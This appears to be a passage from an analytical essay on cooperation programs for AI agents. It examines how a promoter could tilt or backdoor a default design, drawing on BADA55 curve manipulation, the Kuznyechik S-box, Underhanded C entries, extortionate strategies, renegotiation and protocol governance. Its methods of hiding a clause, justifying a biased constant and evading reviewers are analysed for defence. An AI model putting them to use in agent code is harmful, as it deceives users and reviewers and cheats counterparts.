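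The ε-grounded fair bot, which usually simulates its counterpart and copies the result, is very short. In simplified Python-like notation, with C for cooperation, a developer could write it like this:

```
def play(other):
    if random() < 0.05:
        return C
    return other(play)
```

The last line runs the counterpart against this same program. The program has 61 characters, not counting line breaks and indentation. Cooper and colleagues single the design out for its simplicity and robustness, but add that it cannot support every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, even with two players.

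A promoter would find it hard to fit a backdoor into so little text. A public key for checking credentials often has 256 bits, or 64 characters in hexadecimal, so the key alone would be longer than the program. The promoter could not compress the key much either. Fewer than 2^(k−10) programs are more than ten bits shorter than a k-bit string, so a random k-bit string has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of having a description that short.

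The choice of language can change which design counts as simpler. Switching languages changes a text's description length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. That amount hardly matters for a program of a million lines, but it can easily exceed the full length of a 61-character program. If the promoter's language has a built-in command for cooperating with certified agents, a design with a hidden clause could be shorter than a clean one.

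### How a tilt can avoid the count

A condition can be short even if outsiders almost never meet it. For example, checking whether the length of the counterpart's code is a multiple of a million takes only a few characters. If code lengths were spread evenly, one outsider in a million would pass by accident. An insider could pass by adding comments to its code, but so could anyone else who read the condition. A promoter who wants to stop others from copying the trigger therefore has to use a long key instead.

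The promoter can escape this choice by moving the clause somewhere the count doesn't cover. A call to a library, prover or registry takes one line, however much code is behind it. A compiler like Ken Thompson's would insert the clause without adding anything to the source code.

A tilt can also be a single number. Suppose the promoter of the fair bot above raises ε, the probability of cooperating without looking, from 0.05 to 0.6. This makes the program one character shorter, and two copies still form a program equilibrium because ε is below 2/3. But with the payoffs of the original Prisoner's Dilemma, a counterpart that always defects now earns 1 + 3ε = 2.8, while the user earns 1 − ε = 0.4.

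| ε | Average number of nested simulations | Constant defector earns | User earns against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

The defector would still have scored more by cooperating, which gives 3 points, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff will not exploit the higher ε. An agent that also wants to harm the user might. At ε = 0.6, defecting lowers the defector's payoff by 0.2 points and the user's by 2.6, so it is worthwhile for any agent that values a point of the user's loss at more than 0.08 points of its own payoff. At ε = 0.05, defecting lowers the defector's payoff by 1.85 points and the user's by 2.05, which raises the threshold to 0.90. A company that wants to drive a smaller rival out of a market might meet the lower threshold but not the higher one.

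The promoter can also give reviewers a true and respectable reason for changing ε to 0.6, which is that the program needs less compute because the average number of nested simulations falls from 19 to less than one.

### Choosing among natural-looking designs

Cryptographers have long worried that someone might pick constants for a hidden purpose. Many designers therefore use *nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers*, constants from a familiar source such as the digits of π, to make the choice look innocent. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein and colleagues examine how well this works for elliptic curves. They write as advisers to a saboteur who sets the standard and secretly knows how to break a small fraction of the curves that everyone else believes are secure.

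Suppose that this fraction is e, and that the saboteur can choose among N curves, each with a natural-looking justification. If the weakness strikes curves at random, the chance that at least one of the N is weak is

1 − (1 − e)^N, which is about Ne when Ne is small.

If only one curve is acceptable, a weakness that affects one curve in a million would almost certainly be useless to a saboteur. If a thousand curves are acceptable, the saboteur has about one chance in a thousand of finding a weak one, and with a million, the chance is better than even. The public sees only the chosen curve and its justification, not the others the saboteur tried.

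Bernstein and colleagues counted the choices available under rules like those of Brainpool, a German consortium that published a set of curves in 2005. Brainpool started from the digits of the number e (2.718…) and put them through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number of fixed length. It repeated this with slightly different inputs until it found a secure curve. A saboteur could vary every step of such a procedure.

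| Detail of the procedure | Options that Bernstein and colleagues used |
|---|---|
| Starting constant, such as π, √2 or cos(1), or its reciprocal | about 34 |
| Which digits to take, and whether to round them | about 3 |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of the counter that varies the input | 9 |
| Length and byte order of the input | 12 |
| How to derive the curve's two coefficients | 8 |

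Multiplying these rounded figures gives about 880,000 procedures. Bernstein and colleagues put the total at approximately 2²⁰, or just over a million, so they say a saboteur could exploit a one-in-a-million weakness. None of the individual choices looks suspicious, since a saboteur could defend an old hash function as sufficient, a common one as trusted and a new one as the state of the art.

They also tried it. As a harmless stand-in for a weakness, they decided in advance that one of the curve's coefficients had to contain the hexadecimal text "BADA55", which happens by chance in about one in 136,000 curves. They searched roughly one million procedures in a few hours on a computer cluster, and quite a few produced such a curve. The procedure they presented starts from cos(1) and is simpler than Brainpool's. They published a second curve with the same text, partly to convince readers that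 they had not picked the text after the search.

A published random seed gives even less protection. Several standards call a curve "verifiably random" if its coefficients are the hash of a seed that anyone can see. On their website, Bernstein and colleagues (the BADA55 Research Team) point out that checking the seed confirms only the hash. The curve would pass even if somebody had tried billions of seeds and kept the best. The team searched this way for a pattern that occurs once in about four billion curves, and found one of its examples within seven hours on 41 graphics processors.

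### When the rule is to take the smallest

Researchers at Microsoft proposed something closer to a simplicity norm. Their procedure had no hash function or seed, and simply took the smallest coefficient that gave a secure curve. They said that this left no opportunity for manipulation. Bernstein and colleagues disagree, because somebody still has to decide what "smallest" and "secure" mean, which form of equation to use and how large the numbers should be. They count

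4 × 8 × 8 × 2 × 2 × 24 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 294,912

defensible combinations. With a weakness that affects one curve in a hundred thousand, the saboteur could expect to find about three weak curves among these, and the chance of finding at least one is about 95 per cent. Their headline figure for such rules is therefore a one-in-a-hundred-thousand weakness, or about 17 bits of freedom. Removing the hash function helped, but only by a few bits.

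A rule that accepts only the fastest curve leaves a designer far fewer options. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that fewer than 960 curves could qualify, because most of the excuses in the longer list lead to slower curves, and independent programmers can measure speed. Bernstein designed Curve25519, the best-known curve chosen this way, so he has an interest in the comparison. But he and his colleagues deliberately overcounted the options under the speed rule, which makes their estimate less favourable to it. They know of no proposal that leaves exactly one curve.

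None of this shows that anybody has sabotaged a curve. The argument assumes a secret weakness in a small share of curves, and Bernstein and colleagues say they make no claim about real attacks. The counts also depend on what people would accept as natural, which nobody has measured.

A promoter of a cooperation program can favor its own agents without any secret mathematics. It can simulate them under every defensible version of the design and publish the version in which they do best. Suppose the share of the gains that goes to insiders varies roughly at random across versions, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The promoter's expected advantage then depends on how many versions it can try.

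| Versions the promoter can choose from | Expected advantage of the best one, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The promoter's advantage grows much more slowly than the number of versions to choose from. If versions follow a normal distribution, cutting a million of them to ten would still leave the promoter nearly a third of the advantage. Real versions may not follow that distribution, but a norm that only reduces the number of choices is likely to leave some bias in the promoter's favor. That bias could be very hard to see because the program would contain no trigger or suspicious line.

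### Whether reviewers ask

Brainpool's history is a reason not to rely on reviewers' curiosity. Its standard promised data that would let people verify how it had generated the curves. The BADA55 Research Team (2015) wrote a simple program that follows the published procedure and found that it reproduces the 512-bit curve but none of the six smaller ones. Brainpool's website still had no correction in September 2015, ten years after publication.

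A slightly different procedure, published a few years later in an internet standards document, does generate all seven curves. Two early drafts of the document omitted it, and the next draft included it only because the cryptographer Hal Finney asked for it. The two procedures are written in very different styles, so readers could easily miss that they give different results.

A clue was visible in most of the curves, where a long run of digits from one supposedly pseudorandom coefficient reappears in the other because the procedure hashes the same input twice. Johannes Merkle, who worked on later Brainpool documents, called this "unfortunate". Careless engineering explains both problems, and nobody has shown that they weaken the curves. But apparently no member of the public had run the check that was supposed to justify trust in the curves.

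A shorter procedure might have helped, because the mistakes came from a rather complicated method for choosing which inputs to hash. A person can check a four-line program in a few minutes, though someone still has to check it.

### A simple rule that takes three quarters of the gain

A short, fully visible rule can also heavily favor one player. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described *extortionate strategies* for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. These strategies fix the ratio between the two players' gains, whatever the other player does. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual defection gives each player 1. A player can ensure that, in the long run, its average gain above 1 is three times its opponent's.

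X needs only four numbers, the probabilities of cooperating after each possible result of the previous round.

| Previous round | X's payoff | Y's payoff | X's gain minus three times Y's gain | X cooperates next with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only Y defected | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only X defected | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

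This works because the change from X's last move (1 for cooperation, 0 for defection) to its chance of cooperating in the next round is always 1/26 of the number in the fourth column. After mutual cooperation, the chance falls from 1 to 11/13, a change of −4/26. In the other rows the changes are −13/26, 7/26 and 0. Over many rounds the changes must average zero, because X's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling for ever. The fourth column must therefore average zero too, which means that X's gain is three times Y's.

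Y can increase its own payoff only by increasing X's three times as much. If Y wants to earn as much as it can, it does best to cooperate every time. X then cooperates in a fraction f of the rounds, where

f = (11/13)f + (7/26)(1 − f), so f = 7/11.

Y earns 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91 points a round, and X earns 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or about 3.73. X gets three quarters of their combined gain over mutual defection. Y can refuse by always defecting, which leaves both with 1 point a round. Y would then lose 0.91 points and X would lose 2.73, so Y may have some bargaining power if it can credibly threaten to refuse.

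Counting characters would hardly distinguish this rule from tit for tat, which also needs only four numbers (1, 0, 1 and 0). The fractions look odd, and a careful reviewer would ask where 7/26 came from. But the promoter could answer in one sentence that X's gain must be three times Y's, which accounts for all four numbers apart from a common scale. The rule would still be as uneven as before. Length would also hardly distinguish ways to divide a saving, since an equal split and a proportional split each take about one line of code.

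Extortion has limited success because it does badly against players who do not give in. Two copies of the strategy earn 1 each, because each player's gain must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Tit for tat equalises the two players' long-run payoffs, so an extortionate strategy also earns only 1 against it. Mathieu and Delahaye (2017), in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran competitions in which strategies multiply in proportion to their scores. They tested 12 strategies with randomly chosen probabilities, including some of the kinds that Press and Dyson described, against well-known older ones.

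Only one strategy of Press and Dyson's kind did fairly well. This *equalizer*, which fixes the opponent's payoff instead of demanding a larger share, finished fifth of 30 strategies but only fourteenth of 62. Mathieu and Delahaye cite several earlier papers that reached similar conclusions, and write, "To win against any opponent is pretty easy, scoring points is more difficult!" Twelve random examples are a small sample, but the result makes sense because an extortionate strategy has nobody to exploit once the compliant players have disappeared.

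A promoter could avoid part of this problem. Its agents can read code, so they could cooperate with each other and extort only from agents that adapt to whatever they face. The promoter would keep the extortionate rule for its own agents and offer others a default that adjusts its behaviour to earn as much as possible. This default sounds sensible and contains no clause to conceal. Its users would earn 1.91 from each insider, which is more than they would get by refusing, and might never compare it with the 3 they would earn from mutual cooperation.

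### When a short description exposes a designer

The best evidence that simplicity helps reviewers comes from two Russian cryptographic standards, the hash function Streebog (2012) and the cipher Kuznyechik (2015). Both use the same *S-box*, a table that replaces each of the 256 possible bytes with another. Without it, an attacker could recover the cipher's key with simple algebra. The designers published the table but not the method that produced it.

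Two members of the Russian team, Shishkin and Marshalko (2018), later wrote in *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box* that they had found the table by a pseudorandom search for good cryptographic properties. "No secret structure was enforced", they added, and many different formulas can describe any such table.

Léo Perrin, a cryptographer at the French research institute Inria, had already found two hidden structures in the table with colleagues. In *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (Perrin, 2019), he described a third, which was much simpler. Three equations and a few constants generate all 256 entries. There are about 2¹⁶⁸⁴ ways to arrange 256 bytes in such a table, and only about 2^82.6 of them have this structure. A table chosen at random would therefore have it with probability

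2^82.6 ÷ 2¹⁶⁸⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹⁶⁰¹.

In *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, Perrin compares this to winning the French lottery 66 times in a row.

Very few tables can have a short description, whatever kind of pattern people look for, because there are only so many short descriptions. Counting the length of the description therefore answers the objection that Perrin kept looking until he found a pattern, which a patient person could do with any table. Even if the three equations took 1,000 bits to write down, the probability of such a pattern arising by chance would still be only about 2⁻⁶⁰¹. Bonnetain, Perrin and Tian (2019) developed this argument in *Anomalies and Vector Space Search* by looking for the smallest program that computes an S-box. They conclude that tables chosen uniformly at random never have such simple descriptions, and that several of the designers' claims are factually wrong.

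The designers might have chosen at random from the small family of tables with this structure, but Perrin thinks their account would still be misleading. He compares them to someone who promises five random numbers between 0 and 1,000,000, announces 5, 2, 4, 5 and 3, and then explains that they rolled dice. Perrin says the alleged designer told him in October 2019 that the table was random and that the program that generated it was lost.

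The calculation shows that somebody built the table deliberately, but not why. Perrin has found no attack that uses the structure and does not know whether it is a backdoor. He argues that users do not need to know, and should avoid both standards until the designers explain how they made them. *Extended Differential Cryptanalysis of Kuznyechik* (2025) traces some unusually large values in an analysis of the S-box to the structure, but the patterns do not carry over directly to Kuznyechik because the cipher multiplies bytes by a different rule from the one in which the structure appears.

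Here a short description was evidence against the designers, because they had said the table was random. If they had published the three equations at the start, cryptographers could have counted the table's simplicity in its favour and begun to study its effects years earlier. A rule requiring the shortest known description would have forced the designers to publish the equations.

The same method would not have exposed Dual EC. Its constant Q looks random whether or not the NSA kept the secret behind it, so a search for a short description finds nothing either way. Reviewers should still look for a pattern in any constant that a promoter calls random, and if the promoter calls a constant natural, they should ask how many other natural constants were available.

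### Short programs that mislead their readers

Programmers have also hidden bad behaviour in short, readable code. In 2005 Scott Craver of Binghamton University started the Underhanded C Contest, in which entrants write innocent-looking C programs that secretly do something wrong. The 2008 task was to black out part of a picture while leaving a way to recover it. John Meacham's winning program read the brightness of each point as a written number and replaced every digit with a zero. The area looked black, but a bright point had become "000" and a very dark one "0", so the number of zeros revealed much of the original picture.

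The flaw in Meacham's program is in the ordinary code that does the job, not in a trigger or an extra clause, and a reader could explain the purpose of every line without noticing it. In 2015 Linus Åkesson won with a program for checking nuclear warheads, in which two files used the same name for different number formats. The conflict involved a definition in C's standard library, so a reviewer who looked only at the program's own text had little chance of seeing it.

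A real attacker used a similar trick in November 2003, adding two lines to a copy of the Linux source code. The lines looked like a check for an invalid request, but they used one equals sign where C needs two to compare values, which gave whoever made the request full control of the machine. A genuine check would have been one character longer. Linux developers found the change because the copy no longer matched their main records, not by reading the lines.

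These examples show that a short program is not safe just because it is short. They are weaker evidence of how often a reviewer would be fooled, because contest judges publish the best entries and there is no count of the attempts that reviewers would have caught. C also suits such tricks unusually well, since omitting one equals sign can turn a comparison into an assignment. A designer could write a cooperation program's rules in a much smaller language without such traps, which would make a short program easier to trust.

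The evidence from the Russian S-box does not conflict with this. Perrin and his colleagues could test a precise claim mathematically, that the table was random, while a reader of Meacham's program had only a general impression that the code was reasonable. Simplicity seems to help most when it makes an exact check possible, such as a proof that no counterpart can exploit the design.

### A norm that leaves less room

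A simplicity norm works much better if developers fix it before anyone submits a design. Microsoft's researchers published their definition of the smallest curve together with the curves, so outsiders could not tell whether the definition had come first. A standards group could instead announce the language, the method of counting and the permitted sources of constants, and only then invite designs. A promoter could still lobby for a convenient rule, but would have to guess which designs it would favour. The group could take any constants still open from a public lottery drawn after the deadline, using a method it had also announced in advance.

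A design's measured length has to include everything users must trust, such as libraries, provers, registries and sources of random numbers. Otherwise the shortest design will be the one that has moved the most code elsewhere. This puts proof-based designs like DUPOC at a disadvantage, because a prover may have thousands of lines and the ε-grounded fair bot doesn't need one. One solution is to leave out of the count any component that every candidate shares and that people other than the promoter maintain. A service on the promoter's server has no fixed text to count, so the group would have to disallow it or treat its length as unlimited.

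Designers also need to justify every component, including the constants. Perrin and Bonnetain (2019) argue in *Russian Style (Lack of) Randomness* that this requirement makes a trapdoor much harder to hide. Perrin's slides for an internet standards meeting, *Streebog and Kuznyechik* (2019), present the S-box, or substitution table, of AES, the most widely used cipher, as a model. Its designers listed their criteria, including "Simplicity of description", and explained how they had chosen each part. For example, they chose one constant so that the table never replaces a byte with itself.

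But a promoter can easily come up with reasons afterwards, as the million justifications for Brainpool-like curves show. A good reason has to rule out the alternatives. Saving computing time does not justify an ε of 0.6, because an ε of 0.5 still averages only one nested simulation and lets a constant defector earn 2.5 instead of 2.8. It also does not explain why the promoter stopped at 0.6, since 0.65 would save even more time. Reviewers can ask which other values the same reason would have allowed, and what the promoter's agents would have earned under each.

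Developers can avoid some of these arguments by letting users replace the constants. AES's designers noted that anyone who suspected a trapdoor could substitute another S-box, and that even an average one would probably be strong enough. Fair bots with different values of ε up to 2/3 still cooperate with each other, so users could set their own value and the promoter's choice would matter little. Users could not choose their own constants in a rule that divides a saving, because both sides need to use the same numbers.

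Even a careful simplicity norm favors DUPOC over PrudentBot, which is longer because it looks for a second proof, though some users may want the protection from needless generosity that this proof gives them. The mirror image of DUPOC is equally short, but two copies of it defect against each other. Developers therefore have to agree on what a design must do before they can use length to choose between designs, and a promoter may find it easier to influence those requirements than to hide anything in the code.

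## What limits the advantage of whoever supplies the default?

An outsider can have good reason to accept a default that it knows is tilted. If a promoted design pays 15 to the insider and 6 to the outsider, and the insider is certain to use it, the outsider gets 6 by following and nothing by refusing, whether or not it knows about the tilt. The outsider would also do better to accept 3, or even 1, so the promoter has little reason to offer as much as 6. But if outsiders could earn 5 some other way, the promoter would have to offer them more than 5. How much the promoter can take therefore depends mainly on what outsiders would get without its design.

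Refusing can also bring gains in later encounters. Suppose one refusal has a 10 per cent chance of making the insider switch for good to an even design that gives each side 10.5. The refuser loses 6 now and gains an average of 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 in every later encounter, so refusing is worthwhile if the two will meet at least 14 more times. If the chance is only 1 per cent, they have to meet at least 134 more times. An association of small firms might have enough influence to make refusal worthwhile, but a single small firm probably wouldn't.

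### Accepting several designs, and tossing a coin

Outsiders depend less on a default if their agents can also cooperate with agents that use a different design. They can already do this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the four robust designs all cooperate with one another. Oesterheld explains that this is essentially because playing against the ε-grounded fair bot is like playing against a copy of oneself. But copying can't determine which agent gets 15 and which gets 6.

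A developer could write an agent that accepts either the 15/6 design or its mirror image. The agent would never miss a deal, but an insider that accepted only its own design would get 15 every time. The two sides need a selection method that neither controls.

A fair coin is the simplest. If it decides before each encounter which design both agents use, each expects

0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 6 = 10.5.

The loser of the toss has no reason to back out, because it would get 0 instead of 6. Over 100 encounters, luck will usually move an agent's average by less than half a point. But in a single very large deal, one side still gets 15 and the other 6.

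Both sides also have to trust the coin. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) that players can use cryptographic coin flipping or public randomness to check afterwards that everyone kept a promise to randomise. In one common method, each agent picks a secret bit and publishes a commitment, which fixes the bit without revealing it. Both agents then reveal their bits, and the first agent wins if the bits match. The toss is fair as long as at least one agent chose its bit at random. An agent that sees it has lost might refuse to reveal its bit, so the rules should count a refusal as a loss.

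Some roles, such as small buyer and large buyer, can't be swapped, but a coin toss can still decide which rule applies. With orders of 80 and 20 and a saving of 100, a toss between the equal and proportional splits gives the smaller buyer 35 on average. But this method rewards extreme proposals. If the retailer replaced the proportional split with a rule that gave it 95, the smaller buyer's average would fall to 27.5. Outsiders therefore need a say in which rules are included in the toss.

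### Renegotiating after a failed deal

When neither side will accept the other's design or a coin toss, programs can still avoid the worst result. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) give the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting between their users in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, slot 2 is the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both users get 0. An assistant that is confident the other will give way should insist on the slot its user prefers, so if both are confident, the meeting doesn't happen.

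A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the players' programs that never leaves anyone worse off, whatever the programs were, and sometimes makes someone better off. DiGiovanni and colleagues construct one by wrapping each original program in a new program that can renegotiate the outcome. The new program first checks that its counterpart also renegotiates, then computes what the two original programs would do. If the result is wasteful, it looks for an outcome that is at least as good for both sides. If both new programs propose the same replacement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they do what the original programs would have done.

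The assistants could agree in this way to replace a failed meeting with slot 3, but only if both proposed slot 3, so they might fail to coordinate again. In a more flexible version, each program lists all the replacements it would accept, and a shared selection rule picks an efficient one from the overlap. The players also have to agree on the rule, but they have no conflict of interest over it, because each could adapt its list to the other's rule and get the same result.

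The lists also have to depend on the counterpart's program. If the first assistant adds slot 3 to a fixed list, this helps against a counterpart with which it would otherwise have no deal. But against a more generous counterpart, the selection rule might now pick slot 3 instead of something better. A conditional list can include slot 3 only against the first counterpart.

With conditional lists, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players can guarantee themselves the *Pareto meet minimum*, the lowest payoff each would get in any efficient outcome. This is 1 for each person in the meeting example and 6 for each side in the 15/6 game. (The agents could get 6 each on average by using each design with probability 2/7 and making no deal with probability 3/7.) Adding such outcomes to a list never makes a player worse off, because they only replace outcomes that are no better for it. They also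 give the counterpart no more than its own minimum, unless it was already getting more, so the counterpart has no new reason to hold out. A player can keep bargaining for its favourite outcome and still have the guarantee.

The guarantee covers only this minimum. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) prove in a longer version of the paper that players may end up barely above it even if they renegotiate over many rounds and must make some progress in each. If each expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round, both will concede as little as they can until then. In the 15/6 game, they could finish with just over 6 each, although a coin toss would have given them 10.5 each on average.

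Renegotiation also doesn't correct a tilt that the outsider accepts, because the 15/6 outcome is efficient and the programs have nothing to renegotiate. It does change how much the outsider loses by refusing. The table gives the outsider's payoff if renegotiation provides only the guaranteed minimum.

| Outsider's choice | Insider insists on its design | Insider gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Follow, without renegotiation | 6 | 0 |
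| Hold out, without renegotiation | 0 | 15 |
| Follow, with renegotiation | 6 | 6 |
| Hold out, with renegotiation | 6 | 15 |

With renegotiation, neither the outsider nor the insider loses anything by holding out. If both hold out, they get 6 each, so the insider loses its 9-point advantage and the outsider does no better than if it had followed the promoted design.

A promoter whose design is already the obvious choice therefore has a reason to leave out renegotiation. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming nobody punishes a program for being willing to renegotiate. In particular, a counterpart that doesn't renegotiate must treat a renegotiating program exactly as it would treat the original program inside it. An outsider breaks this assumption if it gives way to an insider that won't renegotiate but holds out against one that will. The theorem also assumes that players submit their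 programs simultaneously, whereas a promoter publishes first and outsiders choose after reading the design. DiGiovanni and colleagues list sequential games among their open questions.

Their other assumptions are also demanding. Players know each other's payoffs, can read each other's code exactly and can recognise a renegotiating program by its form. When two programs have the same expected payoff, a player picks the one that accepts more outcomes. The selection rule must never make any player worse off when the players add outcomes that are better for everyone.

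Even if all of this holds, the guarantee may be worth nothing. If two buyers can divide a saving of 100 however they like, giving everything to one of them is efficient, so the minimum for each is 0. If they can use only the equal split or the 80/20 split, the smaller buyer's minimum is 20. A promoter could lower it to 5 by getting a 95/5 split added to the options, even if nobody ever used it.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose a method that doesn't require readable code. In their example, two countries dispute a seaway. One country may win 5 while the other gets 0, they may compromise and get 2 each, or they may fight and lose 10 each. They agree to write their moves on paper instead, and to turn each result into a real outcome with better payoffs. The loser now gets 2 while the winner still gets 5, a compromise gives each country 3.2, and in a fight each loses 5.5. If they choose on paper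 as they would have in reality, neither can end up worse off. But a country that would have won the original dispute still gets more than the other, so this method also preserves much of an existing advantage.

### Changing a design without losing partners

Outsiders have a stronger remedy if they can *fork* the default (copy it and publish a changed version) and their agents can still cooperate with users of the original. In the earlier example, a lead of ten users let a promoter take almost 10 from each newcomer, because leaving meant losing those partners. With compatible forks, the promoter can't take much more than it costs to make one. If a fork costs $5,000 and the tilt costs each user $200 a year, a single user would need 25 years to recover the cost, but a hundred users sharing it would need only three months.

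Compatible forks work well against hidden clauses, because a fair bot without the clause still cooperates with users of the original. They work less well against a division rule that openly favors its supplier, because both sides have to apply the same rule to the same deal. In that case, forks can help only by offering several rules and a neutral way to choose between them.

A licence can protect the right to fork. Model Context Protocol (MCP), the tool-connection standard that Anthropic released, generally uses the Apache 2.0 licence for its code and specification, according to its governance page. That licence lets anyone copy and change the material, and it grants rights to contributors' patents that their contributions would otherwise infringe. It would cover part of the risk in the Rambus case, but not patents held by companies that contributed nothing. The licence doesn't cover trademarks,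 so a fork may have to use another name. If marketplaces accept only agents certified under the original name, the legal right to fork is much less useful.

### Open competitions and divided control

Outsiders can also try to influence the choice of default before anybody has adopted one. NIST let them do this for encryption by holding an open competition. In 1997 it asked for designs for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), published its criteria and required entrants to give up royalties if they won. Fifteen designs qualified. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published the standard in 2001.

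The competition gave experts a reason to attack each other's work. At the first conference in 1998, cryptographers from two rival teams helped find a weakness in MAGENTA, the entry from Deutsche Telekom. Dual EC never faced such competitors. A competition for cooperation programs could go further and award points for writing a program that exploits another entrant's design.

A standards body can still change a design after it wins a competition. For the hash function SHA-3, NIST received 64 entries and selected Keccak in 2012. The next year it proposed lowering some of the security levels to gain speed. There were technical arguments for the proposal, but it came soon after the Snowden leaks, and NIST restored the original levels after public criticism. The entrants and their critics had studied Keccak closely enough to see what the changes would do.

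Competitions suit encryption because nearly all honest users want a secure, fast cipher. But buyers of different sizes want different ways of dividing a saving, and testing can't show which is best. The judges would first have to choose a principle of fairness, and a promoter would lobby over that choice. A competition could still test whether each program follows the chosen principle and resists exploitation.

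After adoption, users can keep the design's author from also controlling its tests and updates. One group could maintain the code and another write the conformance tests, with every update requiring signatures from two of three keyholders. Suppose each keyholder has a 5 per cent chance of being dishonest or losing their key to an intruder. If one signature were enough and only one person could sign, the risk would be 5 per cent. With two of three it is

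3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 per cent.

This assumes the three risks are independent, which is doubtful if the keyholders all work for the same company. Signatures also don't help when signers approve something they don't understand. In the XZ case, a second signer would have had to compare the release files with the public source code to catch the backdoor.

### Who governs agent protocols

A cooperation program could spread through the development kits of today's agent protocols, so the organisations that control these protocols could influence which program a developer sees first.

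Most of these protocols started inside one company and later moved to a shared foundation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) introduced formal governance in July 2025, with a public procedure through which anyone can propose a change (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In December, the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation. It began with Anthropic's MCP, Block's goose and OpenAI's AGENTS.md (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) had already moved to the Linux Foundation, and it joined the new foundation in August 2026 (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026).

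The Agentic AI Foundation sells different levels of influence. Each of its eight Platinum members pays at least $350,000 for a guaranteed seat on the governing board (Agentic AI Foundation, *Members*). Gold members pay at least $200,000 and elect representatives to shared seats. Universities, charities and public bodies can join for free but have no vote. By October 2026 the foundation had 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), so most have little say over its budget or the new projects it accepts.

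A board seat doesn't give a company control of a protocol's text, because each project has its own rules. According to MCP's governance page, only individuals can be members of its technical bodies, and companies have no reserved seats. One reason given in the proposal for these rules was to "prevent capture by any single organization" (Model Context Protocol). Yet the lead maintainers can veto any decision, appoint and remove the core maintainers, and are the only people who can propose changes to the governance rules. Such changes also need approval from two thirds of the core maintainers and from LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company.

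Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in April that Den Delimarsky of Anthropic would become the second lead maintainer, alongside David Soria Parra, who helped create MCP at Anthropic. An engineer from Amazon Web Services joined the core maintainers at the same time. The governance page sets no limit on how many leads may come from one company, so the rule about individuals does less to prevent capture than it seems to. These appointments are not evidence that anyone has favoured an employer, and the rules require maintainers to record their decisions and the supporting discussions where the other maintainers can see them.

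A2A took the opposite approach. During a startup phase, each listed organisation could appoint one employee to the technical steering committee, according to A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*, a charter from before the move. This makes corporate interests visible and stops one company from holding most of the votes, although companies can still vote together. A2A Protocol's documentation requires half the voting members to attend and a majority of those present to approve before an experimental extension becomes official, so three votes could be enough on a committee of eight.

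Governments have so far left most of this to industry. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises voluntary guidelines, support for community-led protocols and research on how agents can prove their identity. It also aims to cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", so developers elsewhere may not regard NIST as neutral.

The payment companies Visa, Mastercard and Ant International plan to share requirements for certifying agents, but each will keep its own verification and decisions, according to Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*. If one network accepted agents that another had certified, an outsider kept waiting by one registry could get certified through another. Each network can still favour its own customers as long as it makes its own decisions.

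Any of these committees could be captured, partly because the people who know enough about agent protocols to run one often work for companies with a stake in its decisions. Publishing members' employers and votes would make capture easier to notice. Compatible forks would reduce the incentive for capture, since a captured committee loses most of its power if users can ignore its decisions and still work with the same partners.

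### When planting a clause pays

Even a promoter that could get a hidden clause adopted might decide that it isn't worth the risk. Suppose the clause earns the promoter g in each period, that users detect it with probability d in each period, and that exposure ends the gains and costs the promoter L. The clause lasts 1/d periods on average, so before discounting it pays only if

g/d > L.

With g = 1, d = 0.05 and L = 30, the expected gain is 20, which is less than L, so the clause is not worthwhile. It would break even if d fell to 1/30.

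| Chance of detection per period | Expected total gain | Does it pay if exposure costs 30? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | No |
| 5% | 20 | No |
| 3.3% | 30 | Breaks even |
| 1% | 100 | Yes |

The promoter can change these numbers by taking less. If g is halved from 1 to 0.5, the loss takes about four times as long to show up in users' average results, so d falls from 5 to 1.25 per cent, the expected gain doubles to 40 and the clause becomes worthwhile for the promoter. Monitoring average results therefore deters large thefts better than small ones. A check that a single bad encounter can trigger has less of this weakness, because halving the number of thefts only halves the chance of detection.

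Slow punishment also weakens deterrence. If the loss follows detection immediately, discounting reduces the expected gains and losses in the same proportion, so it doesn't change whether the clause is profitable. Suppose instead that the promoter values each period 5 per cent less than the one before, and litigation delays the loss by ten periods. At the time of detection, the loss of 30 is then worth only 30 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 18, which is less than 20, so the clause is profitable.

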